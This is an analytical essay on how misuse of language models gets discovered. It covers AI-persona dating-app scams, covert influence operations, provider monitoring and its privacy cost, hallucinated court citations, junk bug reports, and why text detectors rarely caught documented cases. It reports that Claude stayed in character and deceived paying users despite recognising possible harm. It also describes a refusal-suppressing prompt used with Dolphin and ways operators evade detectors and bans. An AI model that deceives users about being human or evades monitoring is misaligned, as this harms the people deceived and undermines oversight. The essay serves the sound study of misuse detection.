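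Each conversation in the second romance scam looked much more innocent. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of their users, while advertising that all the users were human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 messages per person.

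The studio mixed in roughly one real person for every three personas. To convince users that the app was genuine, these workers took video calls and followed them on social media, which Claude could not do. The users, mainly in the United States, had to buy coins to keep chatting once they used up their allowance. Anthropic doesn't say how much users spent or what first led it to the studio.

The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that the user was paying to talk to someone she believed was human. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it might be doing harm, including to users who had disclosed a serious illness, but it stayed in character. So neither the model's refusals nor a filter on individual messages could have reliably stopped the scam. The evidence was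 in thousands of similar personas and in how the studio obtained its accounts, mostly through resellers that hide their customers' locations.

### From a suspicious account to a ban

An investigation can begin with an automatic warning about a user's requests, a tip from another company or an article by outside researchers. Investigators read some of the account's conversations to work out what the user is trying to do. They look for other accounts with the same payment details, internet addresses or stock prompts, and search the web for text the model produced.

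OpenAI combined these steps when it investigated a campaign in Africa. The investigation began with a lead from Meta, which owns Facebook. OpenAI found a ChatGPT account, probably run from Russia, that was used to write articles and posts praising Russia and criticising Ukraine, Britain and the United States. The user sometimes pasted in corrections in Russian and attributed them to a manager.

The investigators found the posts on Facebook pages that claimed to be news outlets in countries such as Kenya, Ghana and South Africa. Facebook's public information showed that people in Russia and Ukraine were running some of the pages. African news sites had published the longer articles, many under the name of Manuel Godsin, a fictitious expert who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI could find no trace of him in the university's library, and his photograph matched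 the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI banned the account and Meta banned the pages, but only after several news sites had published the propaganda.

Unlike an editor with a suspicious story, investigators who start with an account already know which text to look for.

After a ban, the provider can send other companies the account names, web domains and internet addresses it found. It may also inform the authorities and adjust its automatic checks to look for similar behaviour. Anthropic found the Kenyan user through a warning from OpenAI about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban.

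A determined user can keep coming back. In Bangladesh, one person ran 29 Claude accounts to invent news favouring the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. The operator used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts at a time, then turned the results into videos for rural viewers. Anthropic counted at least 300 false stories but found no evidence that they had spread beyond a limited set of channels. It says only that its own investigations uncovered the accounts.

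Anthropic expects this person to try again and has built checks for the same pattern of use, which should catch a careless attempt. But changing the batch size is about as easy as removing an em dash, so some behavioural clues last no longer than textual ones. Checks on payments, devices and phone numbers should stay useful for longer because replacing those costs money.

### Several models in one operation

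By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding operators who used models from more than one company. The person who wrote the Godsin articles also used Google's Gemini for images. The dating-app studio used Claude for its personas, a small model from another company to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model for profile pictures.

Suppose someone ran the same dating apps today, and Claude's output carried Anthropic's watermark. A user who had received 90 messages from one persona would probably have enough text to test, if Anthropic let her use its detector. But if she happened to test messages sent by a human worker, many of them suggested by another company's model, the detector would find no Anthropic watermark and she might conclude that the app was honest.

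Operators can also use a provider's model only for text the public never reads. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included hostile comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

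OpenAI searched for a rare hashtag named in the report and found it on X, the blogging service Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art site. The posts did not appear to come from its own models. The user also had ChatGPT edit other reports, which described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", with 300 staff in one province alone and thousands of fake accounts. Staff had tried open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers.

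Much of this programme was meant to harass critics of the Chinese government. According to the user, staff spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and posed as US immigration officials to frighten another critic. OpenAI couldn't confirm everything the user described and did not say what first drew its attention to the account. A watermark in ChatGPT's output would have appeared only in the internal reports, which none of the targets saw.

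Russian operators did something similar with the fake research centre in Latin America described earlier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Antoniuk reports that they also used it to make fake leaked documents, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign material.

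Machine-written text can still lead a provider to an operation that is mostly human. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with social media posts written by ChatGPT. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The institute misused scholars' names and work, though most of its posts drew few views. A text detector might well have failed to flag the copied articles, since many were real academic writing, but the promotional posts led investigators to them.

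Even a reliable watermark may not identify the service that a person used. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If Claude's watermark had been active, it could have correctly marked a customer's text as Claude's. A customer who then denied using Claude would not have been lying, because he thought the answers came from Kimi.

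### How much outsiders can check

Providers decide which cases to publish, so the published cases can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Companies may also prefer cases that support their own interests. For example, OpenAI needs more data centres, and its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers Chinese users who had ChatGPT write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The same report links a second group of users to fake accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

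OpenAI admits that neither group's posts attracted much attention, but argues that they matter because they show what the operators wanted to achieve. Its findings may be entirely accurate, but OpenAI benefits from discrediting opposition to data centres, and it chose to report on these small campaigns.

Outsiders can check the published web addresses, account names and screenshots, but they can't see the prompts that connect them. They also learn little about how investigations begin. Of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it discovered two through outside tips, and it describes a specific first clue for one other, the French news network. For the remaining six, it mentions only internal detections or investigations.

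Supporters of monitoring can reply that publishing every clue would teach operators what to avoid. They can also point to cases that outsiders have partly confirmed. Voice of America reported on the fake obituaries for Jie Lijian in 2023, more than two years before OpenAI published the Chinese user's account of them. In June 2025, OpenAI welcomed reports by Google and Anthropic because they added to what was known. Reports from several companies are better than reports from one, but readers still can't inspect the underlying records.

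Open-weight models are a more serious gap because providers can't monitor them. Bans can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a system for monitoring the country's mobile phones, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped further design work but left the system running.

Platforms can often act without knowing which model an operator used. The Chinese user complained that platforms had, within days, removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi. OpenAI's models had not written the posts that OpenAI found from that campaign, and the platforms did not need OpenAI's records to remove the accounts. Watching accounts and behaviour is probably the best answer to the problem of open-weight models. It works less well against fraud by private message, where there may be no public posts to compare and victims may not complain until they have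 lost their money.

### The privacy cost

A text detector examines text that its author has sent or published. To monitor accounts, a provider has to store private conversations, most of them from people who have done nothing wrong, and sometimes have staff read them.

This problem is worse because few accounts are abusive. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to people running scams or influence operations, and its automatic checks catch 90% of those and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest. The checks would flag 900 guilty users and about 10,000 innocent ones. If staff then read the flagged conversations, they would read the private conversations of about eleven innocent people for every guilty one.

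Providers can reduce that number by requiring several signs of misuse before a person reads anything. In the 2025 case, Anthropic used its tool Clio, which groups conversations by subject so that analysts can study patterns without opening each one. But somebody usually has to read the conversations before a ban, because a novelist, a journalist and a fraudster may all ask for a convincing romance scam.

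Anthropic's report shows that a provider's analysts can read private data, including passwords, from people they are not investigating. While studying the requests that Moonshot had passed to Claude, Anthropic's analysts found internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. An engineer who thought he was using Kimi had entered them while building a system for a state-owned company. Anthropic published the example to show that Moonshot had exposed its customers.

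Some customers avoid this monitoring by using services that do not retain their conversations. Anthropic found a reseller using one of these services to hide requests made by virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The company argues that providers need to retain some data and verify users' identities before they can safely offer their most advanced biological capabilities. The case for these measures is weaker for everyday writing, where the worst likely outcome is a dishonest essay or a bad magazine story. A company that collected every user's identity documents to prevent those would create a valuable target for thieves.

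Monitoring would do little to help Clarke or a teacher. A person who asks a model for one short story looks like thousands of others who write for fun, and a student who asks for an essay on *Macbeth* may only want an example to study. Neither needs a network of accounts or a batch of 50 requests, and the deception happens later, when they submit the work as their own.

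## The view that rules should judge conduct, whoever or whatever wrote the text

A student who has a model write an essay deceives the teacher by handing it in, and whoever receives a text can set rules for submitting it. On this view, a rule should name a wrong act, such as citing a case that doesn't exist or signing a stranger's name, and the check should test for that act. A lawyer who makes up a precedent misleads the judge as badly as one who copies a made-up one from ChatGPT. The template comments on guns and retirement savings would break a rule against using other people's names, whether or not a model wrote them.

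Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, made a version of this argument in *Watermarking considered overrated* (2023). He thinks readers mostly want to know whether the person named as the author endorses the text, which a digital signature can show. He concedes that students will cheat on essays, and calls this sad, but he thinks the drawbacks of watermarking are too great. Anyone with enough access to a model's internal workings can evade the watermark, so providers would have to deny that access to many people, including some doing useful safety research. This matters less for companies that already keep their models' internals private for commercial reasons.

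### Invented court citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. In 2023, his lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and when Judge Kevin Castel asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. Castel fined them $5,000 under a rule that long predates language models. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

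The case began as carelessness, because the lawyer who used ChatGPT believed the decisions were real. It became deception when the lawyers kept defending the citations after the other side had questioned them. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, and said things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake early. A detector could not have distinguished the carelessness from the deception, because ChatGPT had invented the cases in both.

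Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that it held 690 cases in December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November 2026. About two-thirds are American, partly because US court records are easier to search. The database leaves out false citations that nobody checked or that no court attributed to AI.

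The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models. It may be smaller than it looks, because his total has grown by about 250 more than the sum of these figures. He has probably added some older decisions late, and may later add more from recent months.

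Most of these filings look like carelessness. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the recent British errors came mostly from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. The same report describes a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search. She may not have intended to use a language model.

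Careless filings still do harm. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cites a New York judge's warning that they waste the other side's time and money and may damage the reputations of judges named as authors of bogus opinions. In another case, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. A conduct rule should work this way because a client's argument may be sound even if the lawyer's citations are faulty.

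UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state's courts now require people to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A rule against using ChatGPT would catch less, because it would miss errors made by other tools. UNC Law Library also cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools, which look up documents before answering, still invented material at rates of 17–33%.

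Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes in a legal database, but checking whether it supports the lawyer's argument takes longer because somebody has to read it. Punishment has also been slow to change lawyers' behaviour. Willison (2025) recalls that he "naively assumed" the publicity around the first such case would teach lawyers not to repeat it.

### Bug reports to curl

False claims about software can take hours to check. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that he estimates runs in up to 30 billion places. The project used to pay $500 to $10,000 for each reported security flaw. In May 2025, a user reported a supposed attack, with code to demonstrate it and a record of a debugging session. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, says the report named a function that did not exist in curl, and that the debugging session was fake too.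 Stenberg had already wasted what he called "far too much time" on it.

Stenberg usually suspected machine writing when a report was too polite, too long and full of bullet points, but he still had to examine its claims. He estimates that the share of reports describing a real flaw fell from one in six to one in 20 or 30. Anyone who knowingly sent fake evidence to collect a reward was misusing a model. But Stenberg thinks many people sincerely believed that ChatGPT had found a flaw, which makes their reports careless.

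Stenberg tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts the next day, and shaming people in public helped only somewhat. Curl stopped paying rewards at the start of February 2026, but judging by Stenberg's first figures, this might not make much difference.

By spring, curl was receiving almost no junk reports. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, says that 15–16% of reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the AI reports began. Reports were arriving at roughly double the 2025 rate, and almost all of them involved AI, so curl could no longer sort them by who wrote them. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, though curl had also changed its rewards and reporting system around the same time.

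In October, Stenberg (2026) said in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. A perfect detector would have flagged all of them, so it would not have helped anyone choose which to read. Rejecting the flagged reports would have left real holes in software that billions of devices use.

A rule against false reports doesn't help much when there are too many accurate ones. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026, curl was receiving about ten reports a day at one point that month and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to deal with. The project now limits each contributor to two proposed code changes open at a time, "whether they use AI or not". Since 26 October it has also handled less serious vulnerabilities in public, so more people can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this gives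 attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

### The arXiv submission limit

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and that volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people far above it. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

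The first sign was a surge in submissions to arXiv, with more of what it calls "thin papers of narrow scope" and more dense machine-written papers. According to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, a relatively small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers (Gault, 2026). This can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Some of those authors may be padding their publication lists on purpose, while others may overrate what a model has helped them produce. arXiv permits AI use if authors disclose it and the research is good enough, so not all of the surge counts as misuse, and nobody has published an estimate of how much does.

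Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The increase was 4.4%, but October has an extra day, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Doubling in two years requires average growth of about 3% a month. The limit may have slowed growth slightly, or October may just have been a quiet month. The limit was unlikely to reduce the total by much, because 20,000 people can submit 40,000 papers a month without any of them exceeding it.

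The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. Avasthi (2026) points out that a paper mill, a business that sells fake or worthless papers, can do the same. She thinks the limit will burden students posting thesis chapters, for example, or a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a paper rejected by mistake can use up half of someone's monthly allowance.

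Avasthi discloses that she had Claude organise her complaints into a draft, which she then argued with and revised. Readers can judge her objections by checking them against arXiv's rules, regardless of which sentences Claude wrote.

arXiv also has a rule that punishes a specific act. In May 2026, Dietterich announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. 404 Media lists his examples, which include invented references and a chatbot's offer to make further changes. After the ban, the author must get each new paper accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting it. A leftover chatbot remark does reveal machine writing, but arXiv punishes the author for not having read the paper. An author who uses a model and removes its mistakes has nothing to fear from this rule. One critic quoted in Inside Higher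 Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could look for such evidence at the scale required.

### Signatures and identity checks

A digital signature, Filan's alternative to a watermark, works like this:

1. The author's software creates two linked keys. The author keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. To sign a letter, the software puts the text through a hash function and combines the resulting number with the private key. The result is the signature.
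3. A reader's software uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the letter. If anyone has changed even a comma, the test fails.

A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key approved those exact words. Signatures work for short texts, which watermarks handle badly, and no provider has to cooperate. The reader also needs to know whose key it is, because a campaigner could create 20,000 keys for 20,000 invented residents. Somebody therefore has to check identities at least once before a signature is much use.

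Signed comments would have helped the air quality regulators around Los Angeles, who had no easy way to tell which of the named senders had agreed to the comments sent in their names. If each resident had needed a verified key to comment, nobody could easily have used a neighbour's name. But it would have been harder to object for people who had no identity documents or didn't want to give them to a government agency, and for employees who wanted to criticise a factory's emissions without the owner finding out.

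Signatures don't prevent every kind of flood either. A thousand real residents can each sign a separate letter that a campaign's model wrote for them. Filan would presumably accept those letters, since the residents endorse them, and an official counting opinions might too. But an official who takes individual wording as a sign that each resident has thought about the issue would be misled.

A lighter check is to have someone vouch for newcomers. Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Previously, an academic email address was enough. An endorsement is easy to get for a doctoral student whose supervisor already posts there, but much harder for an independent researcher with no contacts in the field, however good the paper is.

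### Fees, oral examinations and disclosure

A fee could discourage people from sending junk, since every submission would add to the cost. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each security report and paying $20 for each one that proved real. With one report in six confirmed, as at curl before the flood, reporters as a group would have paid $60 for every $20 they received, and most honest volunteers would stop. If the reward were instead $500, the bottom of curl's old range, a $10 fee would be worth paying even if only one report in 50 succeeded, and junk reports succeeded more often than that.

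The fee would therefore have to be adjusted to the reward, and it would always be hardest on people with little money. For a magazine, these include new writers and writers in poorer countries. If a public agency charged for comments, people would have to pay to object to its plans.

Teachers can instead ask students to explain their work aloud. If a student had a model write an essay but then learned the subject well enough to answer hard questions, the teacher has at least found out what the student knows. But 15-minute conversations with each student in a class of 150 take 37.5 hours, nearly a full working week for one assignment. Some students who understand the material will also do badly because they are nervous or are speaking a second language.

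Disclosure takes less effort, but it depends on honesty, as Stenberg's form showed. It can also penalise honest authors if readers think less of work whose author admits to using a model. A duty to disclose AI use is a rule about who wrote the text, because enforcing it means finding out whether a model was involved.

### Where machine authorship is itself the wrong

In some settings the words are supposed to come from a particular person. If a model wrote the winning story in a contest for human writers, the contest is unfair to the other entrants, even if the story is original and contains no lies. A student who submits a model's essay has avoided the exercise. The people who paid to talk to Claude's personas on dating apps wanted to talk to a person, and they would not have been doing so even if every fact in the messages had been true.

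A British assault case from 2026 shows a similar problem in court. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim personal statement. Such a statement is meant to convey, in someone's own words, how a crime has affected them. The officer asked for the highest sentence and a statement that would make a judge "weep when reading". The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The Guardian reports that the force removed the officer from frontline duty. The officer deliberately used a model to sway the court, which a reader could not have known from the statement without the prompt.

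Supporters of conduct rules can rightly answer that "do not use a model" also names an act, but the rule still needs a way to detect breaches. The machine learning conference ICML used phrases hidden in the papers to catch the reviewers who broke their promise. A teacher can have students write in the classroom, which avoids both cheating and false accusations from a detector. A contest that takes entries by email from around the world can't do that. Its organisers could interview the winner, but people can talk fluently about a story they didn't write. A signed declaration wouldn't help either, because a cheat would be willing to sign it.

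A text detector also can't find some breaches of confidentiality in peer review. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a chatbot may have broken the authors' confidence before the chatbot replies. If he reads the chatbot's summary and then writes the review himself, a detector would correctly classify the review as human-written. The evidence would be in his chat history and, if the provider keeps conversations, in the provider's records.

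## How the documented cases came to light

If people need text detectors to deal with misuse, a detector should have caught, or at least been able to catch, some of the documented cases. The table below lists 25 of the best-described cases by first clue, meaning whatever first led someone to suspect a model was involved. Three are new: a spam network on Twitter called fox8, a political network on X, and an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit without telling its users.

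The last column is a judgement, because hardly anyone tested the text at the time. It assumes that the recipient had a good 2026 classifier. The research organisation Epoch AI found that such classifiers almost always catch text from a plain prompt, but miss more when the model has imitated someone's style. They also need enough text to work with. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), an audit of American campaign material, notes that the classifier Pangram works best on complete sentences and more than 100 words.

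| Case | Text | First clue | Could a detector have flagged it before harm was done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made news sites | News articles | Chatbot error messages | Probably |
| fox8 | Tweets | Chatbot refusals | Only across an account's posts |
| Political network on X | Short replies | Chatbot remarks | Only across an account's posts |
| thegentlemetre | Replies of about six paragraphs | Posting speed | Probably |
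| GPT-4chan | Short anonymous posts | Posts all from the Seychelles | Unlikely |
| LKM's news network | News articles | Near-identical articles within three minutes | Probably |
| Stack Overflow (mostly careless) | Programming answers | Plausible but wrong answers | Probably, if long enough |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Court brief | Cases nobody could find | Probably |
| curl | Bug report | A function that didn't exist | Probably |
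| Idaho Medicaid | Comments under 500 characters | Confession | Unlikely: too short |
| Porr's blog | Articles | Confession | Probably |
| Zurich experiment | Reddit comments | Confession | Perhaps, across an account's posts |
| Clarkesworld | Short stories | Editor noticed patterns | Probably |
| ICLR | Peer reviews | Author noticed wordiness and odd requests | Yes: two ran before final decisions |
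| ICML | Peer reviews | Phrases planted in the papers | Probably |
| "Manuel Godsin" | Articles and posts | Tip from Meta | Probably, for the articles |
| Kenyan political tweets | Tweets | Tip from OpenAI | Only across an account's posts |
| GPT-3 medical spam | Spam of unknown length | Provider; clue unpublished | Unclear |
| Bad Grammar | Short Telegram comments | Provider; clue unpublished | Only across an account's posts |
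| Persona business | Comments and likes | Provider; clue unpublished | Only across an account's posts, and not the likes |
| Dating apps | Private messages | Provider; clue unpublished | Only across a persona's messages |
| Date Bait | Advertisements and private messages | Provider; clue unpublished | Unlikely to help: honest people translate too |
| Awami League stories | Stories turned into videos | Provider; clue unpublished | No: viewers never saw the text |
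| Campaign against Takaichi | Internal reports | Provider; clue unpublished | No: targets never saw the text |
| Burke Institute | Posts and copied articles | Provider found posts its model wrote | Unlikely: short posts, human articles |

Providers found eight of the 25 cases, but for seven of those they haven't published what first alerted them. Four kinds of evidence revealed three cases each: messages left by the model, the speed, timing or location of posts, false facts, and confessions. Two cases began with a tip from another company, two with an editor or author noticing something wrong, and one with planted phrases. No case began with a classifier that looks for machine writing. At ICLR, Pangram's classifier was used to measure the problem after Graham Neubig had become suspicious.

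Checks with the supposed authors also uncovered none of the documented cases. In California, such checks revealed that people's names had been misused, but nobody could show that a model had written the letters.

These counts cover only known cases, which are far from a random sample of all misuse. They also depend on what counts as one case. NewsGuard's first 49 websites, for example, are listed as a single row. Percentages calculated from these counts therefore can't show that, for instance, an eighth of all misuse ends in a confession.

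A detector would probably have flagged the text in 11 cases, but that wouldn't always have helped much. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge would have learned from a flag that a model wrote the brief, but somebody would still have had to look up the precedents.

### The fox8 botnet

In spring 2023, ChatGPT often began refusals with "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. The phrase alone was weak evidence of misuse, because 76 of the 100 accounts they examined by hand seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's output.

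Some of the other accounts kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Someone had registered all three within two days in February 2023. The sites took their articles from real publications and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of the sites. The accounts used stolen selfies, followed and replied to one another, and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Yang and Menczer did not identify the operator or document anyone's losses, so the known harm is the deception, some abusive replies and the risk from the software.

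The accounts had posted 1,205 tweets that revealed their use of ChatGPT. In 81% of these, ChatGPT was refusing to write something harmful. This share doesn't show that most of the network's tweets were abusive, because harmless requests rarely produce refusals.

The detectors available at the time did badly. Botometer, which rates Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features, classified almost all the bots as human. GPTZero, a commercial classifier, put the probability of machine writing near zero even for the tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself. OpenAI's classifier gave those tweets very high scores, but its scores for the bots' other tweets were spread across the whole range.

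Averaging OpenAI's scores for each account worked better. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100, compared with 48.6 for a group of human accounts from before ChatGPT. A threshold of 52.7 separated the two groups fairly well.

Yang and Menczer then applied that threshold to a random sample of Twitter accounts. It flagged 815 of the 1,986 accounts that had usable tweets, or 41%. They examined the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious, none of which they could definitely tie to a language model. Many of the false alarms came from accounts with only one or two very short tweets, such as "Thank you" and "amen", which both scored over 60.

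### The political network on X

The following year, the operators of a political network on X (formerly Twitter) made the same mistake as the operators of fox8. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a Clemson University report, describes at least 686 accounts that had posted more than 130,000 replies since January 2024. The accounts posed as conservative Americans. They supported Donald Trump and several Republican candidates for Congress, attacked a World Health Organization treaty on pandemics and defended North Carolina's voter identification law. They also posted about sport, probably to look like ordinary users.

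Collier reports in *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda* that the researchers found many of the accounts through posts that had "broken". In May 2024, for example, one account replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as an AI language model trained by OpenAI. The researchers then found the rest by using account metadata and noticing that several accounts kept replying to the same people.

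In June the operators switched to Dolphin, an open-weight model adapted to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI could no longer see their prompts, but the switch led to more leaks. Dolphin often signed its replies and sometimes added notes about its instructions, including one that the reply "would save kittens". Linvill and Warren traced this to a prompt published by Dolphin's creator, who promised the model a $2,000 tip whenever it obeyed and told it that a kitten would die whenever it refused.

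Collier reports that the campaign of Abraham Hamadeh, a congressional candidate in Arizona, had also noticed a rush of critical messages whenever he posted, but didn't know whom to tell. X removed many of the accounts only after NBC News asked about them, more than eight months after the first post.

Linvill and Warren think the operators were probably American, because they took sides in such specific contests, but nobody has named them. By mid-September the replies had drawn 3,131 likes, about one for every 40 posts. The network's preferred candidates lost both Republican primaries in which it took sides. The replies still gave some people who saw them a false idea of how many real voters held those views.

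### Short posts and long articles

One of the network's replies, a demand for a border wall, is 20 words long, including two hashtags. The audit of campaign material would have excluded it because it left out samples under 70 tokens. But the average account posted about 190 times, so if its other replies were of similar length, collecting them would have provided nearly 4,000 words to test.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by running newer detectors on the fox8 tweets. They measured the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. This probability is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

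| Detector | Single tweets | Average over an account's tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det, trained on other machine-written text | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Best of their own | 0.72 | 0.99 |

They had trained their own detectors on messages in which open-weight models imitated real Reddit and Telegram users. One of these detectors reached about 0.97 with only 20 tweets per account.

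Averaging works because much of a single tweet's score depends on incidental features such as its subject. The effects of these features tend to cancel out over many tweets, while any tendency towards machine-like wording remains. If the tweets were independent, averaging *N* of them would make the difference between bots and people √*N* times larger relative to chance variation, or about 4.5 times larger for 20 tweets. The real gain is smaller because one person's tweets resemble one another.

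Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that newer bots may be much harder to detect, since fox8 used a 2023 model and the dataset contains only bots that had revealed themselves. The method also requires collecting an account's posts, which a platform can do for every account but a voter who reads a single reply usually won't.

A single news article, by contrast, can give a classifier enough text. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, studied 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets. The sites belonged to CopyCop, a network that spread stories for a pro-Russian influence operation. Its operators used a model to rewrite real press articles with a political slant, and some sites impersonated outlets such as *Le Monde*. Icard and colleagues don't estimate how many readers were deceived. They worked from reports by VIGINUM, a French government agency,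 and the research team Insikt Group, but don't say what first exposed the network, so the table omits it.

The median article had 14 sentences, against two or three in a typical reply from the political network. Icard and colleagues tested the articles with a method called RAIDAR, which relies on the tendency of language models to change machine-written text less than human text when they rewrite it:

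1. A model rewrites the article.
2. A program counts the single-character changes needed to turn the original into the new version.
3. It divides that count by the length of the longer version and subtracts the result from 1.

If both versions of a text have 1,000 characters and differ by 300 changes, their similarity is 0.7. Five of the seven models tested changed the CopyCop articles less than articles from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. One model changed them more, and another showed no clear difference.

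This supports the view that a model wrote the CopyCop articles, but the gap between the two collections was small. Which collection an article came from explained only about 2% of the variation in similarity, far too little to judge a single article by. The collections also differed in content as well as authorship, since one was propaganda and the other ordinary journalism. A commercial classifier might well do better on single articles of this length.

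The operators had also left much plainer evidence, which readers could recognize without a classifier. One article contained the model's checklist of its instructions, which listed condemning President Macron and writing positively about Vladimir Putin as completed.

### Cases that nobody sees

None of the 25 cases came to light through a classifier. But the list can include only cases that were discovered, so it doesn't show that other clues are enough to detect misuse.

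A search for leftover messages would have missed much of CopyCop. Icard and colleagues found leaks of some kind in only 238 of the articles, or 9%, and on 50 of the 84 sites. These figures are approximate, because a language model did the searching and nobody checked its results against human judgements.

The fox8 count has a similar gap. All 1,140 accounts came from the 9,112 that had posted the telltale phrase, so the count misses any accounts in the same network that never posted it. Yang and Menczer expected operators to start filtering out such phrases. The people behind the political network and CopyCop evidently didn't do so reliably, which is why we know about their leaks.

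The three confessions offer the best view of more careful operators, since fraudsters can be just as careful but rarely confess. Weiss discarded about half of his model's comments before submitting the rest, and Porr posted only the best version of each article. The Zurich researchers reviewed their model's comments before posting them from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. They used thousands of people's debates without consent. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, calls the forum well moderated, yet its moderators learned of the four-month experiment only after it ended, from the researchers.

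There are almost certainly cases that nobody has seen, and detectors might not find them. Weiss's comments were short, which makes detection harder, and the random test on Twitter produced hundreds of flags, but hardly any of those examined were plausible bots. An operation may also escape notice because nobody reads its posts. In 2026, X said it had found a Chinese network of 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were attacking American data centres. Darren Linvill of Clemson looked for those posts and found 59 accounts and 90 posts with no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

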